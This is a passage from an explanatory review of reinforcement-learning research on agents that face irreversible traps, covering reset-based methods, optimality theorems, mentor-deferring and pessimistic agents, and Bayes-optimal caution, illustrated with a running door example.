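In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck eventually matched the usual method's reward with half as many hard resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with the usual method and earned substantially more reward, perhaps because it spent less training time stuck at the bottom.

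The method uses an ensemble of Q-functions because a single network may be wrong about unfamiliar states. An optimistic agent abandons an attempt only if every network's estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, while a pessimistic agent abandons it if any estimate is. In the grid world, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and the pessimistic agent failed when Q_min was too high. In the robot tasks, the choice between optimism and pessimism made little difference.

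The reset policy's Q-value is a separate forecast that can block an action regardless of the task reward, so it works much like a danger term. But it measures whether the agent can return, not whether anything bad will happen. In one grid world, it kept the agent away from a goal square only because the agent could not leave that square. In the door example, it would keep the agent out of a room worth 20 if that room also locked behind the agent.

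The agent also has to learn this caution. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. At its first door, the agent's decision depends on its networks' initial Q-values. The method also counts every hard reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

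### When there is no reset at all

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested what happens to such agents as mistakes become harder to undo. In one task, the agent has to pass a region that pulls it inwards more strongly than it can push back. A parameter, ρ, controls the region's size. They also built a reversible version with the same layout but a pull weak enough to escape.

At the highest setting, Leave No Trace and two other agents without resets ended nearly every test run trapped. In the twin, none of them did, so the layout alone can't explain the failures. In a task where a robot arm moved objects around a table, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets as the goals moved closer to the edge, and stayed at zero for agents with resets.

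The arithmetic explains why small risks matter so much here. If an agent has a probability ε_t of falling into a trap at step t, its chance of still being free after n steps is

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_n)

As with the delivery robot, even a small constant risk adds up. At 0.1% per step, the agent has less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000 steps. A reset starts the count again. If the risk shrinks fast enough, though, the agent may never be trapped. For example, if the risk were 1% on the first step and halved on every step after that, the agent would have about a 98% chance of never being trapped.

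One agent in the benchmark, MoReFree, did learn to avoid the trap. It plans with a learned model of the environment, and its final policy crossed the dangerous region fast enough to escape capture. But it fell into the trap while exploring, so it does not show how an agent could learn to avoid the trap without falling in first. Shaik and Venkataraman also tested a safety shield that steps in before a failure. The shield could accurately predict whether a state was recoverable, but it mainly helped when the agent could still avoid the danger.

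Other work from 2026 treats resets as a limited resource. *CRONOS* (2026) finds that robots learn less efficiently from their interactions when people reset the scene less often. It tests substitutes that take less human effort, such as returning only the arm to its starting position, which needs no human help, and resetting scenes with low rewards, where the robot may be stuck. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) points out that earlier methods don't account for the time and wear of each attempt when choosing what to practise next. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses models that interpret images and text to run the practice cycle without resets.

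### The same door under different rules

The door example shows how much an agent's caution can depend on these conventions. Suppose the agent must choose between staying and opening the door without looking first. It opens the door if the probability of a trap is below the threshold given in the table.

| What happens in the trap | Change to every reward | Opens the door if p is below |
|---|---|---|
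| The agent stays there forever | None, or any constant | 0.50 |
| The run ends | None | 0.50 |
| The run ends | Add 2 | 0.25 |
| The run ends | Subtract 2 | Opens at any p |
| After one step, the agent restarts in the first room and keeps counting | None, or any constant | 0.91 |

As before, adding a constant to every reward makes no difference when the run never ends. When the trap ends the run, however, the agent stops receiving the constant once it falls in. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes staying worth −10, while the good room and the trap are both worth 0, so the agent opens the door even if it is certain to find a trap.

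The restart also removes any reason to look first, since opening the wrong door then costs no more than looking.

Caution produced by termination therefore doesn't reliably survive a change of convention. If the rule used in training doesn't match what the agent would really lose, the agent learns to misjudge that loss. Suppose an agent trains with the restart and then meets a door with p = 0.8 where there is no restart. It will open the door, because in training that choice was worth 11.2 on average and staying was worth 10, but opening the door is now worth only 4.

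## A theorem about agents that must try everything

An agent trained with restarts can be too bold when its actions can't be undone. An alternative is to let the agent learn in an environment where losses are permanent, and require only that it eventually act as well as possible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, proves that an agent guaranteed to meet this requirement in every environment a computer could simulate will end up either destroyed or *incapacitated*, provided the real environment meets one further condition. Incapacitated roughly means that the agent no longer has any way to destroy itself.

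### What counts as optimal

The environments in the theorem never restart, and what happens next can depend on everything that has happened before. They only have to be *computable*, meaning that a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward to any precision. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the paper scales values so that a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1. On this scale, staying in the first room of the door example is worth 0.5, the good room is worth 1 and the trap is worth 0.

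An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap averaged over time shrinks to zero. Suppose one lever pays out two-thirds of the time and another one-third. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the better lever has to approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent may keep returning to the worse lever as long as the share of time it spends doing so shrinks to zero.

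Both definitions use the best possible value from the agent's current position. An agent in a trap therefore counts as optimal, much as it did under R-MAX's guarantee, because no policy could do better there.

The Thompson sampling agent meets the weak definition. It picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. An agent called Inq meets the strong definition by exploring more when it expects to gain more information. Occasional random actions aren't enough, because some environments have features that appear so rarely that an agent whose random exploration fades over time may never learn them.

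### Why the agent can't stop trying things

The theorem also requires the *No Heaven assumption*, which is that no course of action in the real environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent can still receive the maximum reward now and then, but it can't receive nearly the maximum all the time.

Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent often passes a red button. It has pressed the button five times and nothing good has happened. The proof shows that it must press the button again:

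1. Suppose the agent never presses the button a sixth time, although it has endless chances.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth press, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. A computer could simulate this second environment, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.
4. Without a sixth press, the agent's experience is the same in both environments. Its value stays below 1 by some margin, because of the No Heaven assumption, while pressing the button in the second environment would be worth 1.
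5. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument works for any number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. It also works for any routine a program could carry out, however long, in any situation that the agent could recognise and that keeps recurring. This is the paper's "Try Everything" lemma.

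As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. An agent with this guarantee would have to test the possibility by jumping.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

To complete the proof, suppose a situation keeps recurring in which some fixed routine would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. The agent runs that routine infinitely often, so its chance of surviving falls towards zero, as it does for the delivery robot. Leaving longer and longer gaps between runs only postpones its destruction, because each run still carries a risk of at least ε.

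The agent can avoid this only if the opportunities end, so that no recurring situation gives it a fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call such an agent incapacitated because a capable agent would normally have to lose many other abilities before it became unable to destroy itself. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed even a pen. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had any way to destroy itself. The formal condition can also cover sensible precautions. An agent that permanently bricked up the only dangerous door would count as incapacitated, even if it could still do everything useful.

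The theorem applies to every event, whether harmful or harmless, so it doesn't depend on a definition of destruction. Destruction could be defined as all future rewards being zero, but an agent could arrange for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere, and people might disagree about whether it had been destroyed. For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker because the dangerous situation has to take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

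In the door example, suppose the door hides a trap. The agent can't earn more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the No Heaven assumption holds, and an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually open the door. The probability p makes no difference, because the guarantee has to hold in each possible environment separately. Looking first doesn't prevent this either, because there is a computable environment in which looking shows a trap but the door leads to the good room, and the agent can rule that out only by going through.

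### How far the theorem reaches

An agent whose guarantee covered only the two environments in the original example could stay safe by looking first. It could stay in its room forever if it saw a trap, and it would be optimal in both environments. The theorem therefore depends heavily on how many environments the guarantee has to cover. A designer who can rule out most environments in advance may still get an agent that is both safe and eventually optimal.

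Cohen, Catt and Hutter chose such a broad class so that the result would apply to advanced agents in the real world, which isn't a small set of fully observable states. This is a good reason to study the class, but a useful agent doesn't need to be optimal in all of it. People, for example, do well without testing whether they can fly. A Bayes-optimal agent, which weighs environments by how probable it thinks they are, may also stop exploring, and it isn't asymptotically optimal.

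The theorem doesn't establish when the harm will happen, because asymptotic optimality sets no deadline for exploration. An agent might work safely for centuries before it tries the fatal routine. The theorem also doesn't cover a danger that arises only once, because the proof requires endless opportunities.

Researchers already knew that agents with strong guarantees in ergodic environments fall into any traps that exist. Those agents have to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning. The new result is more troubling because it covers a weaker requirement. An asymptotically optimal agent only has to eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up, and even this is enough to destroy it.

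The authors think their theorem partly justifies the usual assumption of ergodicity, since it shows how poor an explorer's prospects are without it. But the theorem also makes guarantees that rely on the assumption less relevant to the real world. They compare assuming ergodicity with assuming that errors follow a bell curve. An algorithm designed for bell-curve errors often does only slightly worse when the errors are different, but one designed for reversible mistakes may fail catastrophically when a mistake is permanent. Sometimes people can make an environment more forgiving. For example, parents let a child explore places where it might break an arm but not its neck, and the child learns enough there to judge later risks.

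### Mentee

The paper's own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a *mentor*, such as a person or a program that the designer trusts. At each step, Mentee either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected reward under its own beliefs.

Its probability of deferring to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn:

Σ_m Σ_k [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min(1, ηV_{m,k} / m)

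Here m is the length of a possible period of mentoring, and k is how many steps ago it could have begun, from 0 to m − 1. V_{m,k} is the information Mentee expected to gain from that period about both the environment and the mentor's habits, and η sets how readily Mentee defers to the mentor. The weights in square brackets add up to 1. With η = 0.1, an agent that expects 2 bits per step from every period defers with probability 0.2, and one that expects 10 bits or more per step always defers.

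Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring eventually falls to zero. By then, it can predict the results of its own policy and the mentor's. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would detect this and change its behaviour, so in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. The proof requires Mentee's initial beliefs to assign nonzero probability to the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

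Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Other cells, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor. It also earned more than the Thompson sampling agent, Inq and another agent that explores for information, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

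The test favoured Mentee, because its mentor knew every trap and its list of possible mentor policies included the real one. Even in theory, only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and run into a danger that the mentor would have avoided.

### The pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent cautious about its own actions as well. Their agent keeps a list of possible environments, or *world-models*, with a probability for each. It takes the most probable models in turn until their combined probability exceeds β, a number such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across those models.

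Suppose that β = 0.95 and the agent thinks a door has a 3% chance of hiding a trap. The good-room model alone has a probability of 97%, so the agent ignores the trap and opens the door. If p is 10%, the good-room model covers only 90%, so the agent considers the trap as well:

| Choice | Return if the door hides the good room | Return if it hides a trap | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
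| Look, then choose | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Open the door | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The pessimistic agent stays in its room. It opens the door only if p is below 0.05, whereas an agent that maximises its average return opens it at any p below 0.5 if it can't look first. The pessimistic agent won't look, because in the worst case looking wastes a step, so it needs a mentor to get it out of the room.

To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy from its beliefs. It defers if the value of that policy in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. Suppose p is 10%, the agent is sure that the mentor would look first, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent draws the good-room model 90% of the time, and in that model the mentor's policy is worth 0.9, against 0.5 for staying.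 The margin is smaller than this 0.4 difference a fifth of the time, so the agent defers on about 18% of steps, and the mentor will probably look soon. The agent also defers whenever its best worst-case value is exactly zero.

In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. For any event that has never happened before and that a program within set limits of time and memory could detect, a designer can set β close enough to 1 to make the agent as unlikely as desired to be the first to cause it. The designer doesn't have to know how to describe the event.

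The proof reverses the red-button argument. For every new event, there is a world-model that matches the real environment until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever, so no experience can count against the model beforehand. If β is high enough to include this model, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, and the pessimistic agent does something else or defers. An asymptotically optimal agent, by contrast, has to act because the next attempt might lead to heaven.

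The agent's caution comes from its beliefs and objective, without a separate term for danger. But the proof applies equally to harmful and harmless events, so the caution is closer to neophobia than to fear. For example, an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first case of a new disease may also avoid producing the first cure.

The necessary pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

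1 − (1 − β) / (cw)

where w is its initial belief in the true environment, and c is its belief in the version that turns to hell, as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, β = 0.99 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives −9. The designer would need β = 0.99999 for a 99% guarantee. A long initial period in which the mentor takes every action could raise w. If it reached 0.9, β = 0.999 would give about 98.9%.

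Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent could be run only with a very simple set of world-models, and that their performance guarantee sets no limit on how long the agent may take to meet it. The agent also depends on a mentor who won't cause the catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter would rather have the mentor choose actions than watch for dangerous ones, because a person may fail to recognise a complicated route to disaster that they would never have taken themselves.

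The agent doesn't just copy its mentor, though. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability at every step, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. At any level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

### Counting the trap as a loss

The performance guarantees of Mentee and the pessimistic agent have the same loophole as asymptotic optimality. They compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap can meet the guarantee by doing as well as the mentor would in the same trap. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to such guarantees.

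*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) closes the loophole by comparing the agent with the best policy from the start, so falling into a trap counts as a large loss. No agent can meet this standard alone, because it might face a choice like the Heaven or Hell problem, where it can only guess.

Kosoy's agent can delegate an action to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action in every state. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and the advisor. For each stretch of time, it picks a hypothesis according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it delegates if any hypothesis it hasn't discarded implies that the advisor would never take that action.

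The agent can outperform an advisor who is safe but otherwise mediocre, and it needs little help. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the agent's effective horizon 100 times longer. If the hypotheses stay the same, the upper bound on its total loss grows only about 32-fold, and the number of delegations grows about threefold. But the designer must choose the discount factor in advance, and the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

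### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A robot in the real world never sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't ask a mentor about every state. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has to decide which situations are similar enough to ones it has already asked about. In each round, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and its score is the product of these probabilities over all rounds. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions.

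This standard is much harder to meet than a low average number of mistakes. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in only 1% of 10,000 rounds. If each of those 100 mistakes has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 0.6% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that asking for help isn't enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds will almost certainly cause one in the worst case, even when the mentor would certainly avoid it. There can be so many kinds of situation that the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess.

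The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if advice carries over between similar situations. Under the second condition, *local generalization*, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation increases the risk by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The agent gives more weight to candidate policies that agree with the mentor's past answers, and uses these weights to choose a policy. It asks the mentor whenever the chosen policy proposes an action that it has never seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation. It therefore makes few mistakes, and each carries little risk.

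As the number of rounds grows, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both shrink to zero, but they can shrink very slowly. If one number describes each situation, the paper's upper limits over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, are 1% for the added risk and 10% for the share of rounds in which the agent asks. If it takes ten numbers, the limits are about 52% and 72%.

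The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions permanently change its environment. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, under similar assumptions and without resets, even if there are infinitely many states. They compare the rewards of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so a trapped agent gets no credit for making the best of its position. The agent's average shortfall and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both shrink to zero. Unlike Kosoy's, this guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor.

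This agent would ask for help at its first door because it has never seen anything similar. At the next similar-looking door, it would copy what the mentor did. If the first door was safe and the second hides a trap, the agent has no reason to ask again. The local generalization assumption rules out this case, so the guarantee depends on dangerous things looking different from safe ones.

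## Caution in the Bayes-optimal agent

Plaut and colleagues' agents avoid traps by asking a mentor. An agent without a mentor has to weigh the chance of a trap against the chance of something better, and decide whether to find out more first. A *Bayes-optimal* agent does this by following the plan with the highest average return across every environment that its prior treats as possible. It has no exploration bonus and no penalty for danger, so any caution must come from its beliefs and its ordinary reward.

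### Beliefs as part of the state

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities faces a *Bayes-adaptive MDP* (BAMDP). The state of a BAMDP has two parts: the agent's physical state and everything the agent has observed so far, which determines its beliefs. An action can change either part. For example, reading a warning sign changes the agent's beliefs but not its physical state.

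The value of being in physical state s with beliefs b is

V(s, b) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a, b) + γ × the average of V(s′, b′) ]

Here r is the reward the agent expects under its current beliefs, s′ is the next physical state, and b′ is what the agent will believe after seeing the result. The average is over all possible results, weighted by their probability under b. Because the formula uses b′, the agent takes into account how it will act once it knows more.

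Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) illustrate this in *BAMDP Shaping* with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there and earn 21 per meal, or give up 5 in reward to crawl to a bush that has better food in 10% of cases. If the bush is empty, the caterpillar will know to return to the weed and stay there.

Suppose the journey back also gives a reward of −5 and an empty bush gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worthwhile only if a meal at a good bush is worth more than about 90. With a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold falls to about 28, because the caterpillar gives more weight to later meals.

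### The best plan at the door

The same method solves the door example. Staying is worth 10. Opening the door is worth 20(1 − p), or 20 − 20p. If the agent looks first, it can open the door when the room is good, which is worth 20, and stay when the room is a trap, which is worth 10. Looking delays either result by one step, so looking first is worth 0.9 × (20 − 10p), or 18 − 9p.

The agent therefore opens the door at once if p is below 2/11 (about 0.18). It looks first if p is between 2/11 and 8/9 (about 0.89), and stays in its room without looking if p is above 8/9.

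Now suppose the agent can leave the trap after one step without reward. Opening is then worth 20 − 11p on average, which is more than looking whenever p is below 1, and more than staying whenever p is below about 0.91.

| p | Stay | Look first | Open, if the trap is permanent | Open, if the agent can leave the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 17.1 | 18 | 18.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 10 | 14.5 |
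| 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 | 4 | 11.2 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 9.45 | 1 | 9.55 |

At p = 0.5, the agent looks first if the trap is permanent and opens the door straight away if it isn't. The rewards and beliefs about the door are the same in both cases, so the agent looks first only because it couldn't undo a mistake.

A more patient agent is more careful about opening the door but also more willing to look first. With a discount factor of 0.99, it looks first whenever p is between about 0.02 and 0.99. The one step it uses to look matters less, while the many steps it might lose in a trap matter more.

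Raising p makes the door less attractive only because the agent expects to lose more reward, so p isn't a separate danger term. If the bad room were worth 10 instead of 0, the agent would open the door at any p below 1, because it could never end up worse off than by staying. The agent has to forecast harm as one of the things that might be behind the door, without a separate quantity that makes harm count for more than the lost reward.

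### The reward has to make death costly

This works only if the agent's rewards already make the trap bad for the agent. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show how strongly an agent's behavior can depend on the choice of rewards. They study AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is useful for proving what an ideal learner would do.

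AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that, for an agent maximising its return, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent can therefore account for death in its plans without explicitly representing it.

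If rewards are never negative and some action offers a positive return, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If every reward is negative, the same agent chooses certain death whenever it can, because death gives a return of 0 and staying alive gives a negative one. Shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore has the same effect on this agent as subtracting 2 had in the door example when the trap ended the run.

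The reward also has to penalize any harm the designer cares about. If a delivery robot earns points for delivering parcels and loses none for knocking people over, predicting the collisions perfectly won't make it more careful.

### Where a prior on death comes from

The agent's prior must also give death a nonzero probability. If p starts at 0, the agent opens the door at once, because it expects to learn nothing by looking first. Further experience couldn't correct this, since Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities, never raises a probability of zero.

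Experience is a poor source for this part of the prior because an agent that is still learning has never died. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its environment is safe and a 50% chance that it kills the agent with probability 5% per step. If the agent survives 50 steps, it should lower its probability for the deadly environment to about 7%. But about 8% of agents in the deadly environment also survive 50 steps, and they all make the same update. They estimate their risk of dying on the next step at about 0.4%, when it is still 5%.

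The inference is correct on average, because most of the survivors are in the safe environment. Martin and colleagues prove a stronger result for AIXI. As long as it survives, its estimate of the chance of dying from the actions it actually takes falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. It can still expect other actions to kill it, so after surviving a dangerous routine, it may be overconfident about that routine without believing that it can't die.

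An agent can learn about lethal dangers indirectly. It might look behind the door, or notice that a small fall hurts and infer that a large one would be worse. But the inference depends on prior beliefs that connect small falls with large ones, and looking helps only if the agent can recognise a trap.

The missing information therefore has to come from outside the agent's own life. Evolution is one source, because animals that lacked a useful fear were less likely to leave descendants. But Meacham and Bergstrom (2018), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, point out that natural selection may be able to build in knowledge of which signs indicate danger if the environment is uniform and very stable over many generations, but otherwise each animal has to learn them. This fits the broad early fears that Dorfman and colleagues report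 in young animals.

A designer could also write the prior directly, or the agent could watch what happens to others. Another option is *meta-learning*, in which a training program exposes an agent with memory to many tasks and adjusts it to do well across them. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) note in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that this process can produce a Bayes-optimal agent even though nobody writes down its prior. For example, if one in ten training doors hides a trap, the trained agent will act as if p were 0.1. Thousands of simulated agents may die during training, but the training program, like evolution, continues and can use their deaths to improve later agents.

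A Bayes-optimal agent also acts the same way whether or not its prior is reliable. Grau-Moya and colleagues call such agents *ambiguity-neutral*, meaning that they act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities. An agent facing a single door treats p = 0.1 the same whether the figure comes from 10,000 similar doors or is a guess. People are often more wary of the guess. Researchers have built risk-averse BAMDP planners that give extra weight to bad outcomes, and have used the same framework to model how mice approach an unfamiliar object.

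### Priors that prevent exploration

A prior can also make an agent far too cautious. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a *dogmatic prior*, which can make AIXI follow almost any fixed routine because the agent expects terrible outcomes from doing anything else.

Take any policy that a computer could carry out, such as staying in the first room forever. The construction combines two environments:

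1. Start with the mixture of environments that an ordinary AIXI would consider.
2. Create a second environment that behaves just like that mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure from it.
3. Give the second environment 1/ε times as much weight as the original mixture, where ε is a small number.

With ε = 0.05, the agent assigns a probability of about 95% to going to "hell" if it deviates. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.048, on a scale where the maximum value is 1. Staying in the first room is worth 0.5, so the agent stays.

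The agent will never discover its mistake, because both environments produce the same observations as long as it follows the chosen policy. It deviates only if it expects that policy to earn less than about ε. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With the wrong prior, it could stick to a policy that gets only one bit in three right, although random guessing would get half right.

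The agent at the door could tolerate a high p because it knew that looking was safe. Under a dogmatic prior, looking is a deviation too, so the agent can't gather information without risking hell. Even a moderate fear can stop it from looking. If p is 0.5 and looking is normally worth 13.5, the agent will refuse to look if it thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that looking itself leads to hell.

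Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also considers hellish environments, but it can stop repeating the same behavior by deferring to a mentor. A Bayes-optimal agent with a dogmatic prior has no mentor to show it that a new action is safe.

The result applies to Bayesian agents generally, not just AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other sets of environments by giving each environment its own hellish counterpart. But Leike and Hutter note that if the agent knows its environment is an ergodic MDP, and its planning horizon keeps growing, its policy eventually becomes optimal. Such an agent's prior rules out traps, so it assigns no probability to a permanent hell.

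Leike and Hutter deliberately chose a prior that would cause problems for the agent. They describe it as unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural prior. They also discuss forcing the agent to explore more, but warn that this could require actions to which the agent assigns a very high probability of disaster.

### Foxes that give up too soon

An agent can become too cautious even if its prior is exactly right. Meacham and Bergstrom show this with a model of a fox that comes across a series of burrows. The fox gets a reward of 1 for digging up a rabbit, −1 for digging up a badger, and 0 for walking past. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three-quarters in a bad one. The fox knows that the two environments are equally common but not which one it lives in. It has a 5% chance of dying from other causes at each step, which has the same effect as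 a discount factor of 0.95.

Each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three, so the fox only needs to track how many more badgers than rabbits it has found. After a single badger, it is 75% sure that the environment is bad and expects to lose 0.25 on the next dig. It should dig anyway, because the chance of discovering that the environment is good makes digging worth about 1.06 in the long run. Once it has found two more badgers than rabbits, it is 90% sure that the environment is bad. Digging again would be worth about −0.10, so it should stop.

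A fox that stops digging stops learning, so it never digs again. After 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in good environments wrongly think they are probably in a bad one. Only 0.2% of foxes in bad environments make the opposite mistake, because an overconfident fox keeps digging and soon finds more badgers.

The 11.1% follows from the stopping rule. In a good environment, the chance that badgers will ever lead by two is (1/3)² = 1/9. If the foxes waited until badgers led by three, the share that wrongly gave up would fall to 1/27, or about 3.7%. But foxes in bad environments would also suffer for longer, and the average return across all foxes would fall from about 3.67 to 3.61. Stopping at a lead of two hurts the unlucky foxes in good environments, but it is the best rule for a fox that doesn't know whether it will be unlucky.

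This asymmetry doesn't depend much on the chosen numbers. Meacham and Bergstrom varied how common badgers were in each environment, and in over 93% of the combinations more foxes were wrong in the good environment than in the bad one.

In a second version, the fox can listen at the burrow before deciding. One burrow in five holds a badger, and finding one carries a penalty of 19. Badgers are much noisier than rabbits in a good environment but only slightly noisier in a bad one, so the fox has to learn how much noise is worrying. The best policy is to dig at any burrow quieter than 0.11 on the model's scale of loudness and avoid any louder than 0.81. Between those levels, the decision depends on what the fox believes about its environment.

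Listening teaches the fox a little even when it doesn't dig, so it can no longer get stuck forever. But easily obtained information like this reduces the problem only as far as it is reliable. After 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in good environments are still too pessimistic, while 4.5% of those in bad environments are too optimistic.

The badgers can hurt a fox but never kill it, so the burrows aren't traps. An animal hurt early on may remain too timid, whereas fatal dangers may have the opposite effect and make the survivors too bold. Two foxes with the same prior and rewards can also behave differently because of what happened in their first few burrows, which is another reason to doubt that an animal's hesitation is innate.

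### Why exact planning is impractical

The fox can plan exactly because one number sums up all it has learned, but most agents have more to keep track of. An agent with two actions, each with two possible results, has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible histories after only 20 steps. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014) explain in *Better Optimism By Bayes* that exact planning is intractable even with very few physical states, because the agent also has to plan for every set of beliefs it might come to hold.

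Thompson sampling avoids this work by planning for only one randomly drawn environment. In the door example, it never looks first, because it opens the door immediately if it draws the good room and stays if it draws the trap. At p = 0.9, an agent that draws a new environment at every step has a 10% chance of opening the door each time. Its average return is about 5.8, compared with 10 for staying.

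Thompson sampling can be inefficient even when there is no danger. Guez and colleagues describe a corridor with a reward at one end, where the agent starts in the middle and doesn't know which end has the reward. A Thompson sampling agent that redraws its guess at every step wanders at random. If each end is ten steps away, it takes 100 steps on average to reach either one, while a Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and reaches an end in ten.

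*Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning* (BAMCP) plans by simulating many possible futures:

1. The program draws one environment from the agent's current beliefs.
2. It simulates a run in that environment, favouring actions that did well in earlier simulations while still trying others.
3. It records the return under the history of actions and results that led to it.
4. It repeats this many times and takes the first action with the highest average return.

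Suppose p is 0.5 and the simulated agent looks behind the door. It sees a trap in about half of these simulations and a good room in the rest. The program stores the two histories separately, so it can find that the agent should stay after seeing a trap and open the door after seeing a good room. The program never has to update the agent's beliefs within a simulation. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) identifies those updates as the reason a simpler version of the method couldn't scale to most problems.

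BAMCP approaches the Bayes-optimal plan as the number of simulations grows. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method is limited by planning time, not directly by the number of states. BAMCP can be optimistic inside a simulation because a simulated death only uses up computing time. But a small number of simulations can miss a rare danger. If an environment has a 1% chance of containing a trap, 100 random draws have about a 37% chance of never including it.

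Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP on a task where mistakes can carry a large penalty. The agent sees the features of one mushroom at a time, such as its colour and smell, and decides whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −15, and ignoring a mushroom gives 0. The data cover 8,124 mushrooms, of which 51.8% are edible, so eating a randomly chosen mushroom gives an average reward of about −4.6.

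BAMCP earned a positive return over 150 steps without any examples to start from. Its prior assumed only that mushrooms fall into groups with similar features, which wasn't an exact description of the data. Thompson sampling with the same prior did worse, both with and without initial examples. Guez and colleagues suspect that Thompson sampling was too optimistic. The comparison supports the idea that planning matters as well as beliefs, although a bad mushroom here only lowers the return and the agent can always eat another.

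### Bonuses as corrections for bad judgement

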